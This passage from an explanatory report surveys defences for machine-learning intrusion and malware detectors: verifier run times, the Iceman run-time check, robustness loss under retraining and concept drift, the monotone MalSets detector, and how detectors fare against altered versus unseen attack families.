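| CROWN-IBP | 0.19 seconds | 2 days |
| α-CROWN | About 14 seconds | More than 5 months |

The times for the two verifiers, CROWN-IBP and α-CROWN, cover 100 runs per input. A company checking whether an input is robust within only one fixed limit needs a single run. If all runs take equally long, a single run takes about 0.002 seconds with CROWN-IBP and 0.14 seconds with α-CROWN, so CROWN-IBP is faster than smoothing. Exact verification can take much longer on larger networks.

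Another option is to do the slow work in advance. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani (2024), in *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, present Iceman, a run-time check for detectors made of decision trees:

1. Before deployment, a verifier examines small changes to the labelled flows that the developers have collected. Whenever a change produces the wrong label, it stores the range of values for each feature.
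2. In use, Iceman compares each new flow with the stored ranges, giving more weight to the features that matter most to the detector.
3. If the flow lies inside or close to them, Iceman treats it as a probable evasion attempt and adjusts the priority of the alert.

Iceman was 5 to 115 times as fast as OC-Score, an earlier check for evasion of tree ensembles. The preparation took 33 to 155 minutes, depending on the dataset, and developers have to repeat it whenever they retrain the detector.

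However, Iceman doesn't certify the label of a new flow. It assumes that adversarial examples lie in or near the stored ranges. The tests allowed changes of at most 0.5% of a feature's range, and the verifier that produced the stored ranges also produced some of the attacks. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani didn't test an attacker who tries to avoid the ranges. The false positive rate was 0% on two datasets, 2% on a third and 4% on the fourth. If a million flows arrived in a day and 0.1% were attacks, a 4% false positive rate would produce almost 40,000 false alarms.

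### When the detector changes

Malware writers change their code in response to defences. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that they often submit early versions to public scanning services and modify them until no scanner flags them. Benign software and traffic change too. As new inputs differ more from the training data, a detector gradually becomes less accurate, a problem known as concept drift. The usual remedy is to retrain the detector with some recent samples labelled by experts, which is slow and expensive.

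Retraining changes the detector's parameters, so a certificate for the old parameters does not apply to the new ones. For example, a detector that flags an input when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1 has an L2 radius of 0.71 at (1, 1). If retraining raises the threshold to 1.8, the detector still flags this input, so an ordinary accuracy test would show no difference, but the radius falls to 0.14.

The company therefore has to certify its test files again after every update. For RS-Del, a test set of 10,000 files requires 50 million runs of the classifier. Methods that build the guarantee into training take longer still. Chen and colleagues needed three days for a classifier of Twitter spam links, which may be acceptable for monthly updates but is too long for daily ones. The test files also have to be recent, because certified accuracy on last year's malware may not apply to this year's. *Concept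 Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out that it is often unknown when a malware sample was created, so sorting files by age can be difficult.

An update can also remove robustness that developers achieved through special training. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that monthly retraining on ordinary samples raised the evasion rate of adversarially trained Android detectors from 0.1% to 19.4%, while updates that included adversarial examples kept it at 0.6%. The study measured these rates against a fixed attack, so an attacker who adapts to each update might do better. Smoothed detectors could lose robustness in a similar way if developers first train them on noisy copies of samples but update them with only clean ones. The certificates would remain valid, but their radii would probably shrink.

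Some detectors adapt to drift by matching the features of new, mostly unlabelled samples to those of older, labelled ones. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, existing defences assume that the data doesn't drift, so robustness learned on the older samples may not carry over to the newer ones.

### Guarantees that survive retraining

A guarantee can survive an update if it follows from the detector's design and doesn't depend on particular parameter values. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested this with MalSets, a monotone detector for Android apps. It treats each app as a set S of text strings, such as the permissions the app requests and the system functions it calls. A language model turns each string into a list of numbers, and a small network φ converts that list to a shorter one. MalSets then keeps only the largest value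 in each position:

r_j(S) = max of φ_j(s) over all strings s in S.

The final score is a weighted sum of these values, with no negative weights. For example, if an app has r = (0.9, 0.2) and the weights are 1 and 0.5, its score is 1.0. If the attacker adds a string with the values (0.1, 0.7), r becomes (0.9, 0.7) and the score rises to 1.25. Added strings can never lower the score, because they can't reduce a maximum.

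The guarantee holds for any values inside φ. A function in the last layer turns whatever numbers training produces into positive weights, so retraining can't break the guarantee.

Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured the results over 30 months. The attacks inserted at most 100 pieces of code from benign apps into each malicious one. The researchers calculated how these additions would change the features but didn't build every altered app. None of the five kinds of attack evaded MalSets after any update.

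In a harder test, the attacker altered all new malware, and the altered apps entered the retraining data. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct and is 100 for a perfect detector. The last column gives the share of detected malware that the detector classified as benign after the attacker altered it in the harder test.

| Detector | F1 without attack | F1 when all malware is altered | Evasion rate |
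|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 38.1 | 9.1 | 80.7% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 23.9 | 0% |
| MalSets design without the monotone rule | 48.1 | 36.7 | 24.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 0% |

The monotone rule lowers MalSets' score by almost ten points when nobody attacks. When the attacker alters all malware, MalSets with the rule scores best, but only slightly higher than the version without it. The rule is therefore most useful to a company that expects many attackers to add benign content.

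MalSets also handles new features better than older monotone detectors. Those detectors use a list of strings fixed during training, but 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never appeared in the training year. The language model can process any string, and using it instead of a fixed list raised the F1 score from 35.0 to 38.4.

An F1 score of 38.4 is still low. For instance, a detector would get this score if it caught 38.4% of malware and 38.4% of its alarms were correct. About one in ten apps in the test was malicious. If only one in a thousand were malicious, as in the company's files, a far smaller share of the alarms would be correct at the same false positive rate.

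As with other monotone detectors, the guarantee does not cover attackers who remove or disguise features. It also applies to each version of the detector separately, so an update can lower a malicious app's score enough that the new version misses it.

### Altered attacks and new attacks

Drift can also bring kinds of attack the detector has never seen. Some researchers use slightly altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones. Zaro tested whether this works on CIC-IDS2017, a standard dataset of network traffic, after other researchers had corrected errors in it.

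The first test altered flows from six families of known attacks. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features by limited amounts, at most roughly doubling a typical feature. For the second test, Zaro removed one family at a time from the training data, retrained each detector on the other five and measured how much of the missing family it caught. Both tests used a target false positive rate of 1%.

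| Detector | Altered known attacks caught | Attacks from unseen families caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The first column shows results against the strongest attack tested, and a better attack might lower the figures for the two neural networks. For the two tree-based detectors, Zaro also used mixed-integer programming to search for every evasive change within the limits. This search certified at least 99.8% of a sample of attack flows for the random forest and almost all for XGBoost. A detector can therefore have nearly perfect certified robustness to small changes and still miss most attacks from families absent from its training data.

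The two measurements differ because an altered flow stays close to the attack it came from, while a new kind of attack may look completely different. A certified region around a flood of requests normally contains no port scans. All four detectors caught every unseen distributed flood, probably because the training data still included similar floods from single computers. The detectors caught between 6% and 48% of unseen port scans.

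Flood and colleagues similarly found that a network verified for small changes around known flows did no better than an ordinary one on new data. Zaro's results also show that a buyer can't use robustness scores to tell which of two detectors will catch more new attacks. The two tree-based detectors have the same score, but the random forest caught almost twice as many attacks from unseen families.

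The exact percentages are less certain than the gap between the columns. The random forest caught over 80% of unseen port scans in two of five training runs and about a quarter in the other three. One family had only 32 test flows. Most of the altered flows had feature values that contradicted one another. When Zaro corrected these contradictions and repeated most of the attacks, the gap remained about the same. On a second dataset, the gap was between 16 and 68 percentage points for three of the detectors.

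Zaro also trained three of the detectors on earlier traffic and tested them on later traffic. The gap remained, and the false positive rate rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. At 1.6%, the company in the first example would get about 6,000 more false alarms a day than it had planned for. The company therefore has to check the detector's threshold regularly, even if every certificate is still valid.

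### Legal requirements

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani write that the European Union's AI Act requires technical solutions to make systems resilient to AI-specific vulnerabilities. They cite a 2023 article, published before the act became law. Their description doesn't mention certificates, and a requirement worded that way would allow other defences, such as adversarial training or run-time checks.
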